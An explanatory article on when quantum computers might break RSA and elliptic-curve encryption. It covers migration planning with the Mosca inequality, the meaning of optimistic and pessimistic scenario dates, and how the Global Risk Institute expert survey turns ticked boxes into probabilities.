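# When will quantum computers break encryption? Published scenarios, migration deadlines and complacency

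## Why does it matter when a quantum computer can break encryption?

Most secure communication on the internet depends on the difficulty of two mathematical problems, factoring large numbers and finding discrete logarithms. Ordinary computers cannot solve either in a practical time at the sizes in everyday use. A quantum computer, which stores and processes information in the quantum states of atoms, electrical circuits or light, could solve both if it were large and reliable enough. Specialists call such a code-breaking quantum computer a cryptographically relevant quantum computer, or CRQC. Nobody has built one. Surveys, models and government agencies still give dates for its arrival, because replacing the threatened cryptography takes years and the people responsible must decide when to start.

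### What public-key cryptography does

Public-key cryptography gives each user two linked keys, a public one to share and a private one to keep secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can read it. The holder can also use the private key to add a digital signature to a file, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature is genuine and that the file has not changed since.

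A browser uses both when it connects to a bank. The bank's server proves its identity with a signature, and the two machines use public-key methods to agree on a new secret key. A symmetric cipher, in which both sides hold the same key, then encrypts the traffic, because it is much faster than public-key methods. Public-key methods are also used in systems few users see. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by Google researchers, lists firmware updates, electronic passports, encrypted messaging, remote access to cloud servers and domain name records among the systems that rely on elliptic curves.

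In each pair of keys, the public key is easy to compute from the private one, and the encryption is secure because the reverse is hard. In RSA, named after its inventors Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, the user picks two large prime numbers and publishes their product. Anyone who can factor the product can compute the private key. RSA-2048, the common version, uses a product 2,048 binary digits long, or more than 600 decimal digits.

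Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a rule for adding points on a curve. The starting point P is public. The user picks a secret number m, adds m copies of P together and publishes the result, Q. Finding m from P and Q is the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) states this problem for P-256, a standard curve with 256-bit keys. As keys get longer, the difficulty of the best known attack on an ordinary computer grows faster for elliptic curves than for RSA, so 256-bit elliptic-curve systems (ECC-256) offer similar security to RSA with a key an eighth as long. Breaking either system might take an ordinary computer billions of years, according to Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*.

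### Shor's algorithm and error correction

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published a quantum algorithm that solves both problems efficiently. Using longer keys would not prevent the attack, because the work it requires grows too slowly with key length. In the simple version that *Resource Estimation via Efficient Compilation of Key Quantum Primitives* (2026) describes, the number of operations grows with the cube of the key length, so doubling the length of an RSA key makes the attack only eight times as long. By contrast, doubling the length of an elliptic-curve key squares the work for an ordinary computer.

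A quantum computer can hold many values together, in what physicists call a superposition, but a measurement returns only one of them. Popular accounts often leave out this limit and say that the computer tries every key at once. Shor found a way to make the unhelpful outcomes largely cancel, so that the measurement gives a clue to a repeating pattern in the arithmetic behind the public key. An ordinary computer can then work out the private key from that pattern.

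The quantum bits, or qubits, that hold these values are fragile. Contact with their surroundings and imperfect control both disturb them. According to *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the French hardware company Alice & Bob, the algorithm needs billions of operations without an error, but a machine without error correction can run only thousands.

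Error correction spreads one reliable qubit over many unreliable ones. A physical qubit is a single piece of hardware, such as one trapped ion or one superconducting circuit. A logical qubit is the protected unit that a group of physical qubits encodes together. The machine keeps measuring the group for signs of error, and a conventional computer works out what to correct. Redundancy has a price, since every added component can fail too. Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, a paper from the quantum computer maker Quantinuum, give the rule that governs the trade. The failure probability of the encoded circuit scales as

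$$p_L \propto \left(\frac{p}{p_{\text{th}}}\right)^{\frac{d+1}{2}}$$

where p is the chance that a physical component fails, p_th is a threshold that depends on the code, and d, the code's distance, measures its size. If components fail at a tenth of the threshold rate, raising d by two cuts logical errors tenfold. If they fail more often than the threshold, a bigger code makes matters worse.

Below the threshold, adding physical qubits can make a quantum computer reliable. The surface code, the best-known scheme, typically needs a few hundred to a few thousand physical qubits for each logical one, according to Physics World. A toy calculation in *Resource Estimation via Efficient Compilation of Key Quantum Primitives* uses 4,096 logical qubits for RSA-2048 and 729 physical qubits for each, or about three million physical qubits in total. More careful designs need far fewer, and the estimates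 have been falling for years.

### Why symmetric ciphers are much safer

Symmetric ciphers lack the regularity that Shor's algorithm exploits in factoring and discrete logarithms, so an attacker would use Grover's algorithm, a general search method, against them. It finds one item among 2<sup>n</sup> in about 2<sup>n/2</sup> steps, so a 128-bit key could be found in roughly 2<sup>64</sup> steps. Given this large theoretical saving, Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, expected quantum computers to weaken symmetric cryptography significantly. Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* lists it as not affected. Google's view looks closer to the truth in practice, because 2<sup>64</sup> steps at one per microsecond take more than half a million years, and a 256-bit key raises the count to 2<sup>128</sup>. Babbush and colleagues likewise see no credible threat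 from using Grover's algorithm to reverse hash functions, the digital fingerprints that many systems use.

A strong symmetric cipher is not enough to protect web traffic, because the key for a session usually comes from a public-key exchange at the start. If that exchange used RSA or elliptic curves, an eavesdropper who recorded the session could later use a quantum computer to recover the key and decrypt the conversation. A disk encrypted with the same cipher is not exposed to this attack if its key never travelled over a network.

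### Recorded traffic and forged signatures

Anyone able to tap a cable can copy encrypted traffic today and keep it until a quantum computer can decrypt it, a strategy called "harvest now, decrypt later". If the sender switches to stronger cryptography next year, that will protect traffic sent after the switch but not the copies already recorded. This hardly matters for the details of a payment card that expires in three years, but medical records or the identity of an informant may need to stay secret for decades.

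Early machines would break keys slowly, which would limit the damage. Browsers usually agree on a new key for each session, so an attacker would have to break each recorded session separately. Pappalardo and colleagues estimate that the machine they propose would take about an hour to break one ECC-256 key. At that rate it could break fewer than 9,000 keys a year, so its owner would have to choose targets.

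Forging signatures, unlike decrypting recorded traffic, can only affect what happens after the quantum computer exists. A phone checks the signature on an update when the update arrives, so an attacker who obtains the signing key fifteen years from now cannot change what the phone accepted today. Google still gives good reasons not to delay replacing signatures. Signing keys tend to live longer than encryption keys, and organisations use them in many more places. Some manufacturers fix the public key in the hardware. One signing key can also authenticate many files over many years, so attacking it is a far better use of scarce quantum computing time than decrypting one recorded session.

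Repair would also be slow. Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Computing* notes that an organisation can remove malware or patch a bug once someone finds it, whereas replacement cryptography generally takes years to develop. Patching would itself be compromised, because devices use digital signatures to verify updates. If a device cannot tell a genuine update from a forged one, its maker can no longer rely on updates to fix it.

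### The replacement, and how long there is to install it

The remedy for both harms is post-quantum cryptography, a set of encryption and signature methods that run on ordinary computers and rely on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently with a quantum computer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) called for candidates in 2016 and published its first three standards in 2024. One of them, ML-KEM, lets two machines agree on a secret key, and Google already uses it in the Chrome browser. The other two are signature schemes. Adopting the standards takes work, because an organisation has to find every place where it uses the old methods, often inside products it bought from someone else. Babbush and colleagues also point out that the new methods use substantially more computing resources than elliptic-curve cryptography.

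Whether an organisation has enough time depends on three durations. Mosca and Piani (2024), in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024*, define them as the shelf life (how many years the data must stay secret), the migration time (how many years the replacement will take) and the threat time (how many years until an adversary has a code-breaking machine). Data is exposed if

$$\text{shelf life} + \text{migration time} > \text{threat time}$$

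This is the Mosca inequality, put forward by Mosca in 2013. Mosca heads a company that sells quantum-safe products, as disclosed in the 2024 report, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on that. The last message sent under the old cryptography, on the final day of the migration, has to stay secret for its full shelf life from that day. If the quantum computer arrives before the shelf life runs out, anyone who recorded the message can read it too early.

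An organisation fails the test if its data has a shelf life of 10 years, its migration takes 8 and the threat time is 10. It sends its last vulnerable message in year 8, and that message must stay secret until year 18. The quantum computer arrives in year 10, so the message is exposed for the last eight years of its shelf life. The longest safe migration time is the threat time minus the shelf life, which here is 10 − 10 = 0 years. To be safe, the organisation would have to finish migrating today, even though the quantum computer is a decade away. With a threat time of 8 years, the result is −2, which means that everything the organisation sent over the past two years is already at risk.

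If the other figures stay the same, the advice depends on when the machine arrives. At a threat time of 15 years, the longest safe migration is 5 years, which is still too short for an eight-year project. At 18 years, the project just fits if it starts now. At 25 years, it could start seven years from now and still finish in time.

For digital signatures, how long a secret must be kept doesn't matter, so migration only has to finish before a quantum computer can forge the signatures. But migration can take a very long time, because it isn't complete until the last device that trusts an old key is out of service.

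An organisation can decide how long its secrets must last, and it can at least estimate how long migration will take by surveying its own systems. But it has to rely on someone else's estimate of the threat time, which is how long it will be until a quantum computer can break encryption.

### How far today's machines are from an attack

The best current quantum computers fall short of what an attack on RSA-2048 requires by a factor of about 100,000. This estimate comes from *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (Proctor, Hart and colleagues, 2026), which measured the largest random circuits that leading processors could complete to a fixed standard of accuracy. Google's 105-qubit Willow completed 216 operations, and IBM's 156-qubit ibm_boston completed 204. Quantinuum's Helios has only 98 qubits but reached 1,504 operations, helped by a design in which any qubit can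 interact with any other. An attack on RSA-2048 would need about 250 million on the same scale. The conversion is approximate, and some of the paper's authors work for Quantinuum, but no plausible correction would close the gap. Speed is a smaller obstacle, since the processors already work at or close to the rate that a five-day attack would require.

Those scores are for bare physical qubits. When Proctor and colleagues encoded up to eight logical qubits on Helios with a simple code, the score dropped to 40 because the code's overhead outweighed its benefit. Lavasani and colleagues have since shown much stronger protection on the same machine. When they ran random operations from a restricted set, known as Clifford operations, on pairs of logical qubits, they measured about seven errors per 100,000 operations. Their lowest error rate came from a larger code and an easier task, in which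 a single logical qubit only had to hold its state. With 73 physical qubits, they measured about five errors per million correction cycles. *'A new record in quantum error correction'* (Hughes, 2026) reported this as a record low. Each step up in code size, from 13 qubits to 37 to 73, cut errors about twelvefold. The lowest rate is uncertain by roughly a factor of two because it rests on three failures in 29,000 runs, but the twelvefold trend matters more because it suggests that modestly larger codes could reach much lower rates. Error rates would have to fall that much, since at five per million a logical qubit would suffer some 5,000 errors in a billion cycles. Helios also has room for only one logical qubit of this kind, while Babbush and colleagues estimate that an attack on ECC-256 needs about 1,200.

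In July, IBM (2026) and the University of Chicago announced a run with more logical qubits but weaker protection against errors. It used 70 logical qubits, with error rates about ten times lower than the hardware's, and completed 2,415 two-qubit operations and 468 T gates, a type of operation that is demanding under error correction. The ECC-256 attack needs at least 70 million Toffoli gates, each of which requires several T gates. IBM presented the run as beyond the practical reach of classical computers, but *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* (2026) reports that classical calculations soon produced the exact probabilities of all its samples.

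How far today's hardware falls short depends on which future machine one assumes. Babbush and colleagues estimate that breaking ECC-256 would take just under 500,000 superconducting qubits with error rates like those of Google's present chips. Pappalardo and colleagues estimate that only 22,593 qubits could break RSA-2048 in 3.14 days, but these are "cat qubits", which are designed to suppress one of the two main kinds of hardware error. The estimate assumes that the suppressed kind strikes a given qubit about once a century, and no laboratory has measured anything near that. Atoms held by lasers look closest. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) gives its estimate in its title, and a laboratory has already assembled an array of 6,100. According to Physics World, nobody has yet computed with that array, and the 10,000-atom machine would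 take three years to break one ECC-256 key and 120 years to break RSA-2048.

None of these gaps can be converted directly into years. Babbush and colleagues argue that progress comes in jumps, when engineers overcome a particular obstacle to scaling, and that quantum computers may break a 256-bit elliptic curve soon after they first break a toy 32-bit one. They also expect research groups to publish less as they get closer. An organisation that waits for a public demonstration may then have too little time to respond, so it has to plan around forecasts.

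## What do the optimistic, baseline and pessimistic scenarios mean, and why publish three?

Forecasts of when a quantum computer will be able to break encryption often give three dates, with labels such as optimistic, baseline and pessimistic. *The Quantum Threat to Blockchains*, published in May 2026 by Project Eleven, gives 2030, 2033 and 2042. Project Eleven, which sells post-quantum tools, also publishes the assumptions behind each date. Its model starts with about 3,000 physical qubits in 2026. If that number triples every year, and error rates, error correction and the attack itself also improve quickly, a machine can break RSA-2048 in 2030. If the number doubles every year and the rest improves more slowly, the date is 2033. If it grows by half each year and the attack does not improve at all, the date is 2042.

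### Scenarios, forecasts, worst cases and deadlines

Each of those dates belongs to a scenario, which is a set of assumptions and the date they imply. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC (2007), defines scenarios as "alternative images without ascribed likelihoods of how the future might unfold" and distinguishes them from forecasts. Project Eleven gives the date that follows if qubit numbers triple every year, but no probability that they will.

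A forecast states how likely an event is by a given date. In 2023, the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein forecast a 50% chance that a secret quantum computer would break RSA-2048 by 2029 and a 50% chance that a public one would by 2032. He restates both forecasts in Bernstein (2026). In *Quantum Horizon*, a study of the threat to Bitcoin and Ethereum, Gershteyn and Alber (2026) expect a longer wait, putting the chance of a code-breaking quantum computer at about one in six by 2035, 30% by 2040 and 60% by 2050.

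The Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts like these afterwards, takes the stated probability, subtracts 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and squares the result, so lower scores are better. If nobody has built the machine by the end of 2035, Gershteyn and Alber score (1/6 − 0)², or about 0.03. Bernstein's 50% by 2032 implies at least 50% by 2035, so Bernstein scores 0.25 or worse. If somebody has built it, Gershteyn and Alber score (1/6 − 1)², or about 0.69, and Bernstein scores 0.25 or better. Judging who forecasts well requires many outcomes, not just one. Scoring also requires knowing the outcome, which is a problem for Bernstein's 2029 forecast because the owner of a secret machine would not announce it.

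A scenario without a probability cannot be scored this way. If the machine arrives in 2037, Project Eleven can correctly answer that none of its three sets of assumptions came true. Observers can still check the assumptions, for example by counting qubits each year, but the dates cannot turn out wrong. Even so, the company's chief executive, Alex Pruden, calls the result a "forecast" in the press release from Project Eleven (2026). To get probabilities, the company would have to run the model many times with randomly varied inputs, which it lists as future work.

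Choosing a worst case means deciding how bad an outcome to prepare for. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines a "reasonable worst-case scenario" as the worst plausible version of a risk, leaving out highly unlikely extremes. Such a scenario can still be assigned a probability. For example, the UK government estimates a 5–25% chance, over five years, of a pandemic in which up to half the population falls ill.

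Many governments plan to replace their vulnerable cryptography by 2035, but that doesn't mean they expect a quantum computer capable of breaking it to arrive that year. They could keep the deadline even if forecasts changed, or change it because the work was taking longer than planned.

### Why the labels reverse

"Optimistic" can mean that a quantum computer arrives early, which the physicists trying to build it would welcome, or that it arrives late, which is better for anyone whose secrets it would expose. "Conservative" is also ambiguous, because a cautious engineer promises a late delivery while a cautious defender prepares for an early attack.

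This has confused even specialists. In January 2025, Kaveh Bashiri of BSI, Germany's federal office for information security, posted *BSI study "The status of quantum computer development"* (Bashiri, 2025) on pqc-forum, NIST's mailing list for post-quantum cryptography. The post announced a new version of the study and gave a "conservative estimate" that code-breaking quantum computers "are likely to be available within 16 years". John Mattsson, a cryptographer at Ericsson, took this to mean that people who are conservative about security should prepare for such a machine by 2040, while people who are conservative about their investments should not expect one by then.

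Bashiri answered that the study was cautious from the viewpoint of quantum researchers, who believed "with high probability" that the machine would exist within 16 years. That makes 2040 a late estimate, with arrival probably sooner, so a bank would be wrong to treat it as the earliest date worth worrying about. The 16 years also assumed steady progress along established lines. According to BSI's *The status of quantum computer development*, most of the possible surprises could shorten the wait to less than a decade.

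Bernstein asked in the thread for clearer wording in the study itself, and recalled having to translate the "optimistic" and "pessimistic" predictions of the Global Risk Institute's expert survey for a talk on security. Bernstein pointed out that a quantum computer arriving late is a pessimistic outcome for people working on the technology but an optimistic one for security.

The thread also showed that people giving dates may have different machines in mind. Mattsson had cited Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, who expected very useful quantum computers in 15 to 30 years. Bashiri replied that a government's code-breaking machine need not make commercial sense, and compared it to the Apollo programme rather than SpaceX. Bernstein distinguished between secret attacks, public demonstrations of an attack, and machines useful to the public. Bernstein's median date for secret attacks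 is three years earlier than the one for public demonstrations, and most useful applications come later still.

The labels are less confusing if they refer only to time. In an early scenario the machine arrives sooner than expected, in a central scenario at about the expected time, and in a late scenario later than expected. The table sorts three published sets of scenarios this way and keeps the original labels in quotation marks. One set comes from *Quantum Resource Requirements for Breaking Elliptic Curve Cryptography*, a preprint from November 2025. Shaw, chief analyst at the industry research firm Global Quantum Intelligence (GQI), published another in April 2026.

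| Source | Early | Central | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Eleven | 2030, "optimistic" | 2033, "moderate" | 2042, "pessimistic" |
| *Quantum Resource Requirements for Breaking Elliptic Curve Cryptography* | 2029–2031, "optimistic" | 2031–2033, "realistic" | 2033–2035, "conservative" |
| Shaw | about April 2029, "reasonable worst case" | 2032, "most likely" | none |

Project Eleven sells to defenders but calls its early date optimistic, as a physicist would, while Shaw calls a date only a year or so earlier a worst case.

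### What the central date stands for

A baseline, or central date, may be a median, meaning the machine is equally likely to arrive before or after it. It may instead be the single most likely year, or the year in which a trend reaches some target. These dates can be years apart.

Shaw gives 2032 as the most likely year for a quantum computer to break ECC-256 in "offline" attacks, such as decrypting recorded traffic, for which a slow machine is good enough. Large engineering projects can run decades late but cannot finish before today, so the possible dates probably extend much further after the most likely date than before it. If so, the median date is later than the most likely one, and the machine could have less than an even chance of arriving by the end of 2032. The size of the gap between the two is unknown because GQI's public summary gives no probability for either of its dates. The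 summary also doesn't specify how unlikely an arrival before April 2029 would have to be for Shaw to leave it out of a "reasonable" worst case.

The preprint assigns a probability of 25–35% to the early window, 50–65% to the central one, which is its "primary projection", and 75–85% to the late one. These figures make sense as cumulative probabilities, meaning the chance that the machine has arrived by then, and another table in the preprint lists them in that form. They cannot be the chances of arrival within each window, because they add up to at least 150%. The late window has the highest probability because the chance that something has already happened can only rise with time, so the figures don't show that the machine is most likely to arrive between 2033 and 2035.

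It is unclear which year in each window the probabilities apply to. The table attaches 30% to 2029, 55% to 2031 and 80% to 2033, the first year of each window, which puts the median shortly before 2031. But the preprint also has a fourth, speculative scenario for 2027–2029 with a probability below 10%, which is hard to reconcile with a 30% chance by 2029. If the probabilities apply to the last year of each window, the median moves to shortly before 2033. On either reading, the "conservative" scenario is not especially late, because 20% of the probability lies beyond its date.

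The central window is where several published targets roughly meet, not a trend: IBM's plan for 2,000 logical qubits in 2033 or later, Quantinuum's plan for a fault-tolerant machine by 2030, and a 2033 date from DARPA, the US defence research agency. The DARPA date is weak support because the agency's programme is meant to find out whether any design can be useful by 2033, which doesn't imply that the agency expects one to be. In the preprint, "baseline" refers to the unimproved attack, with 2,330 logical qubits, and not to the central scenario.

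Project Eleven's 2033 date is the closest to a continued trend, although the company chose the growth rates itself. Even a proper median can mislead. Gershteyn and Alber combine expert surveys, whose answers centre on 2038–2040, with a hardware model that centres on about 2052. The combined forecast has two peaks, and its median, near 2046, falls in the dip between them. An organisation that adopted 2046 as its baseline would be planning for a date that is not especially likely under either the surveys or the model. Gershteyn and Alber therefore recommend ignoring the median and using the probability that quantum computers will break encryption by a given year.

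### What several dates are good for

The simplest reason to publish several dates is that a single date looks more certain than it is. Three dates show that the forecast is uncertain, but they are a poor measure of how uncertain. The preprint's windows span six years and Project Eleven's dates span twelve, while Gershteyn and Alber's 80% range spans 28 years, from 2032 to 2060. Readers can easily mistake the years between an early and a late scenario for a similar range, but nobody has calculated the chance that a quantum computer able to break encryption will arrive in those years.

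Publishing several dates can also reveal the assumptions behind them. A reader who doubts that anyone can triple the number of qubits every year knows which of Project Eleven's dates to distrust, and Pruden invites others to put in their own figures. Readers can make these checks only if the publisher states the assumptions. In December 2025 Bashiri announced another version of the BSI study. BSI's web summary now also said that the wait could fall to about 10 years if demonstrations of a newer family of error-correcting codes went well. Daniel Apon, another member of pqc-forum, could not see how this followed from the rest of the summary and asked the list where it came from.

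A security planner can best use several dates to test whether a decision depends on them. The organisation in the earlier example has data with a shelf life of 10 years and a migration that takes 8. If it starts migrating at the end of 2026, it finishes at the end of 2034, and the last secret it sent under the old cryptography expires at the end of 2044. Any quantum computer that can break that cryptography before then exposes some of the data. Three possible arrival dates are the end of 2032, Shaw's central year; the end of 2036, close to BSI's 10 years; and the end of 2046, near Gershteyn and Alber's median.

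- If the machine arrives in 2032, the organisation is still two years from finishing. Recorded messages from as far back as the end of 2022 are still sensitive, and new ones sent under the old cryptography are readable at once.
- If it arrives in 2036, the migration is over, but everything the organisation sent during those eight years is still sensitive.
- If it arrives in 2046, the last secret expired two years earlier and nothing is exposed.

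The organisation should start now whether 2032 or 2036 is the better estimate. Even the late date leaves room for a delay of only two years. If the organisation waits five years, its last secret expires at the end of 2049, and data is exposed under all three dates. By contrast, an online shop whose records are sensitive for one year and whose migration takes three would be safe from the end of 2030, before any of the three dates.

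Other decisions do depend on the date. Suppose the first organisation could pay to finish in four years instead of eight. This would halve the amount of exposed traffic if the machine arrives in 2036, but would give no extra protection if it arrives in 2046. Whether to pay therefore depends on how likely each date is, which scenarios alone don't show. Gershteyn and Alber put the chance of a machine at 30% by 2040 and 50% by about 2046, so the chance before the end of 2044 lies between those figures. An organisation that keeps to the eight-year plan accepts roughly that chance of exposure.

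### Choosing a convenient date

Critics can object that three dates let readers pick the one that suits them. A manager with a tight budget has reason to prefer 2042, and a vendor 2030. Some publishers also stress a particular date to prompt action.

Climate research offers evidence that readers fix on one scenario. In *Scenarios*, a history of the IPCC's use of them, Cointe describes six published in 1992 with explicit advice to use the full range, but users often took a single high-emission scenario as their baseline. Researchers later warned against treating another high-emission scenario as "business as usual", because its assumptions about coal had become implausible. Climate modellers have mostly refused to attach probabilities, for fear that people would mistake scenarios for predictions. Cointe sees these episodes more as disagreement about what a baseline is than as misuse. Either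 way, a set of scenarios without probabilities gives an organisation planning a migration no reason to prefer one date to another.

Publishing a single date would not solve this. BSI gave one figure, and Mattsson could derive opposite advice from it for security planners and for investors. Probabilities make it harder to choose a date for convenience. A manager who assumes that no such machine will exist before 2046 would have to defend an assumption with about an even chance of being wrong, on Gershteyn and Alber's forecast. But the probabilities are also uncertain. Gershteyn and Alber weight the surveys and the hardware model equally because they have no good reason to favour either. Raising the surveys' weight from a quarter to three quarters raises the chance of a machine by 2035 from 8% to 24%.

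### When all three scenarios share a mistake

Three scenarios can also share one wrong assumption, however far apart their dates are. All three of Project Eleven's scenarios are for an attack on RSA-2048, although the report is about blockchains, which mostly use elliptic curves. Project Eleven acknowledges that a capable machine could arrive much earlier if elliptic curves are easier to break. It is hard to tell how much earlier from its model, because the main bottleneck there is the number of logical qubits. The model requires 1,000 of them for RSA-2048, and recent designs for attacking ECC-256 need at least as many. But those designs would run for minutes instead of days, so they could tolerate more frequent errors and use fewer physical qubits, an advantage that none of the three dates reflects.

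The climate scenarios had a similar weakness. Many of those that met the international temperature targets relied on removing carbon dioxide from the air with technologies that did not exist at scale. Cointe reports that critics traced this to features the models shared, such as selecting the cheapest solution. Because the technologies appeared in so many scenarios, they came to look unavoidable.

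The preprint calls it historically unlikely that all its sources are wrong in the same direction, because the sources are independent. But IBM is one of the companies that DARPA's programme is evaluating, and IBM and Quantinuum both have commercial reasons to announce early dates. The preprint's historical parallel, the American, Soviet and British atomic bomb projects, is worse. The preprint says these converged on similar dates between 1942 and 1945 and turned out to be right, but the Soviet Union first tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain in 1952, and the British wartime project had by then merged into the American one.

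Comparing methods that do not share assumptions is a better check. Estimates from the surveys and the hardware model that Gershteyn and Alber combine differ by at least 12 years, twice the time from the start of the preprint's early window to the end of its late one.

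## What do experts expect, and how are their answers turned into odds?

Mosca and Piani have surveyed quantum computing researchers every year since 2019 for the Global Risk Institute, which studies risk in the financial sector. The latest edition, *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, came out in March 2026 and puts the chance of a code-breaking quantum computer at 28–49% within ten years and 51–70% within fifteen. The experts answered by ticking boxes that each covered a range of probabilities, so the ranges in the report reflect the width of those boxes and are not margins of error.

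### Who answers, and what they are asked

Mosca and Piani pick candidates from a list of more than a hundred leading figures in the field. To follow changes of opinion, they try to keep the people who answered in 2019. Some candidates never reply, and others decline because they have no time or their employers forbid it. Thirty-two people answered in 2024. The 26 who answered in 2025 included Peter Shor. Most of the 2024 respondents worked at universities, though a growing number also had a role in a company.

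The main question, worded the same way in every edition, is how likely it is that within the next 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 years someone will build a quantum computer able to factor a 2048-bit number in less than 24 hours. Mosca and Piani explain in the 2024 edition that a vaguer question, such as when quantum computers will be useful, would mean different things to different people.

The question as worded covers both secret and public machines but excludes slow ones. A machine built to the design by Pappalardo and colleagues would not count because it would take three days to break a key, although its owner could use it to read recorded messages.

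For each period, the expert ticks one of seven boxes. The table gives the lowest and highest probability that Mosca and Piani assign to each box, and the number of experts who chose it in 2024 for the ten-year period.

| Answer | Lowest value | Highest value | Experts, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely unlikely (under 1%) | 0% | 1% | 4 |
| Very unlikely (under 5%) | 1% | 5% | 11 |
| Unlikely (under 30%) | 5% | 30% | 7 |
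| Neither likely nor unlikely (about 50%) | 30% | 70% | 5 |
| Likely (over 70%) | 70% | 95% | 3 |
| Very likely (over 95%) | 95% | 99% | 2 |
| Extremely likely (over 99%) | 99% | 100% | 0 |

The probability ranges experts choose from are deliberately narrow at the ends of the scale and wide in the middle. When an event would be disastrous, a rise from below 1% to a few per cent matters more to a risk manager than a rise from just under 30% to just over it.

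### From ticked boxes to percentages

Mosca and Piani reduce the answers to two averages. The "optimistic" one, in the physicist's sense of an early machine, gives every expert the highest value in the chosen box:

$$\frac{4(1) + 11(5) + 7(30) + 5(70) + 3(95) + 2(99)}{32} \approx 34\%$$

The "pessimistic" one uses the lowest values:

$$\frac{4(0) + 11(1) + 7(5) + 5(30) + 3(70) + 2(95)}{32} \approx 19\%$$

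If every expert had given an exact figure inside the chosen box, the average would have fallen somewhere between 19% and 34%. The width of this range depends only on the widths of the boxes they chose. If all 32 had ticked "about 50%", the range would be 30–70%, even though everyone gave the same answer. If half had ticked "extremely unlikely" and half "extremely likely", it would be only 49.5–50.5%. A confidence interval, by contrast, would widen as the experts disagreed more.

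The real panel disagreed a good deal. In 2024, 15 of the 32 experts put the ten-year chance below 5%, while five put it above 70%, and those five account for two thirds of the lower average. The median answer was "under 30%". One respondent put the odds near zero for ten years and at exactly zero for five. Another refused to go above 50% for any period, reasoning that in 20 to 25 years researchers will either have built the machine or have understood what prevents it.

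Whether an average is the right summary depends on its use. It does not describe a typical expert, but a bank with no reason to trust one expert over another can reasonably adopt it as its own probability. A median, by contrast, would be the same whether those five experts said 70% or 99%. Mosca and Piani warn that averages are not necessarily the best estimates. In 2024 they also invited exact figures as a check on the boxes, but only 12 experts supplied them.

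### How much did opinion change in 2025?

The ten-year range rose from 19–34% in the 2024 edition to 28–49% in the 2025 edition, the highest in the series. Ivezic (2026), in a review also titled *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, reports that 13 of the 26 panelists chose "about 50%" or higher for the ten-year period, compared with 10 of 32 the year before. Six of the 26 went above 70%. The respondents cited better error correction, notably on Google's Willow chip, and a May 2025 estimate that fewer than a million physical qubits could break RSA-2048.

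Ivezic also writes that the lower average rose from 14%, which would mean it doubled in a year, but Mosca and Piani give 19% for 2024. The 14% is probably the same edition's upper average for five years, cited by mistake.

Part of the rise comes simply from asking a year later. "Within ten years" ended in 2034 for the 2024 panel and in 2035 for the next one, and the extra year adds to the odds. In the 2024 answers, the lower average climbs from 19% at ten years to 39% at fifteen, or about four points a year. The upper average climbs from 34% to 62%, or between five and six points a year. A panel whose views had not changed would therefore have given about 23–40% a year later. The remaining rises of about five and nine points need another explanation. By the same reasoning, the upper average's rise from 31% in 2023 to 34% in 2024 was probably not a sign of faster progress, since the extra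 year alone would have added more than three points.

The wide boxes can exaggerate what remains. If three of 26 experts move from "under 30%" to "about 50%", each one's highest value goes from 30 to 70, and the upper average rises by

$$\frac{3 \times (70 - 30)}{26} \approx 4.6 \text{ points}$$

The lower average rises by 2.9 points. But an expert whose private estimate went from 29% to 31% would also have moved to a higher answer range, so three changes that small could account for half of the nine points.

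Chance can also shift the averages in a panel this small. If the 2024 and 2025 panels were random samples from a large pool of experts, their upper averages would differ by nine points or more about one time in three, even if the pool's opinion had stayed the same. This estimate is rough because the panels were not random. Some people also presumably answered both times, which makes a change more meaningful. Experts probably became more confident during 2025, as their comments suggest, but the survey cannot show by how much.

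### Who is missing from the panel

Ivezic, whose consulting firm advises organisations on quantum threats, criticises the panel for being small and shrinking. It had 37 members in 2023 and 47 in an earlier edition from the Global Risk Institute. The 2025 panel had twelve members based in Europe, nine in North America, three in Asia and two in Oceania. None worked in China, although the respondents consider it the most likely challenger to North America within five years. Ivezic also says that few members come from the companies building the machines or from laboratories that do classified work.

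Most of those who answered a question on covert research thought it could shift the date by two years or more. People missing from the panel might know of progress that the panel has not seen, or they might equally know of obstacles. Their absence makes the odds less certain, but it does not show that the odds are too low.

Mattsson (2023) has the opposite worry, that the panel is too close to the work. In the pqc-forum thread *$2050 that no quantum computer will break RSA2048 before 2050. Any takers?*, Mattsson argued that people are too optimistic about their own projects, and that fusion researchers in 1930 would also have promised working reactors within 20 years. A professor in another area of quantum research had told Mattsson that a code-breaking machine would not exist for at least a century, if ever. Mattsson also quoted Adi Shamir, a co-inventor of RSA, who had just said the risk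 was 30 or 40 years away.

Nearly half the 2024 respondents gave a chance below 5% for the next ten years, so their near-term answers don't look like those of a panel of enthusiasts. Mattsson's objection is stronger for the distant future. Of the 32 respondents, 28 gave a chance of 70% or more within 30 years, and people who think a quantum computer is impossible seldom work on building one. Bernstein, replying to Mattsson, agreed that companies have a reason to exaggerate but defended the survey because it documents its method and puts numbers on the risk.

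Mosca and Piani concede most of the statistical points. In their 2024 edition, they warn about the small panel, the coarse answer categories and the changes in membership. They also track the 14 people who had answered every survey since 2019, to separate changes of opinion from changes of panel. This is a good way to deal with turnover, but it can't show what people who never took part think.

### The wrong target and old news

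The survey has no question on elliptic curves. Shaw, in *Q-Day Accelerated Timeline Across Wider Attack Surface*, calls the long focus on RSA-2048 "materially misguided" because recent designs would break ECC-256 much earlier, and Ivezic agrees. A machine that can factor a 2048-bit number in a day could almost certainly break ECC-256 as well, so the chance that ECC-256 becomes breakable within ten years should be at least the published 28–49% for RSA.

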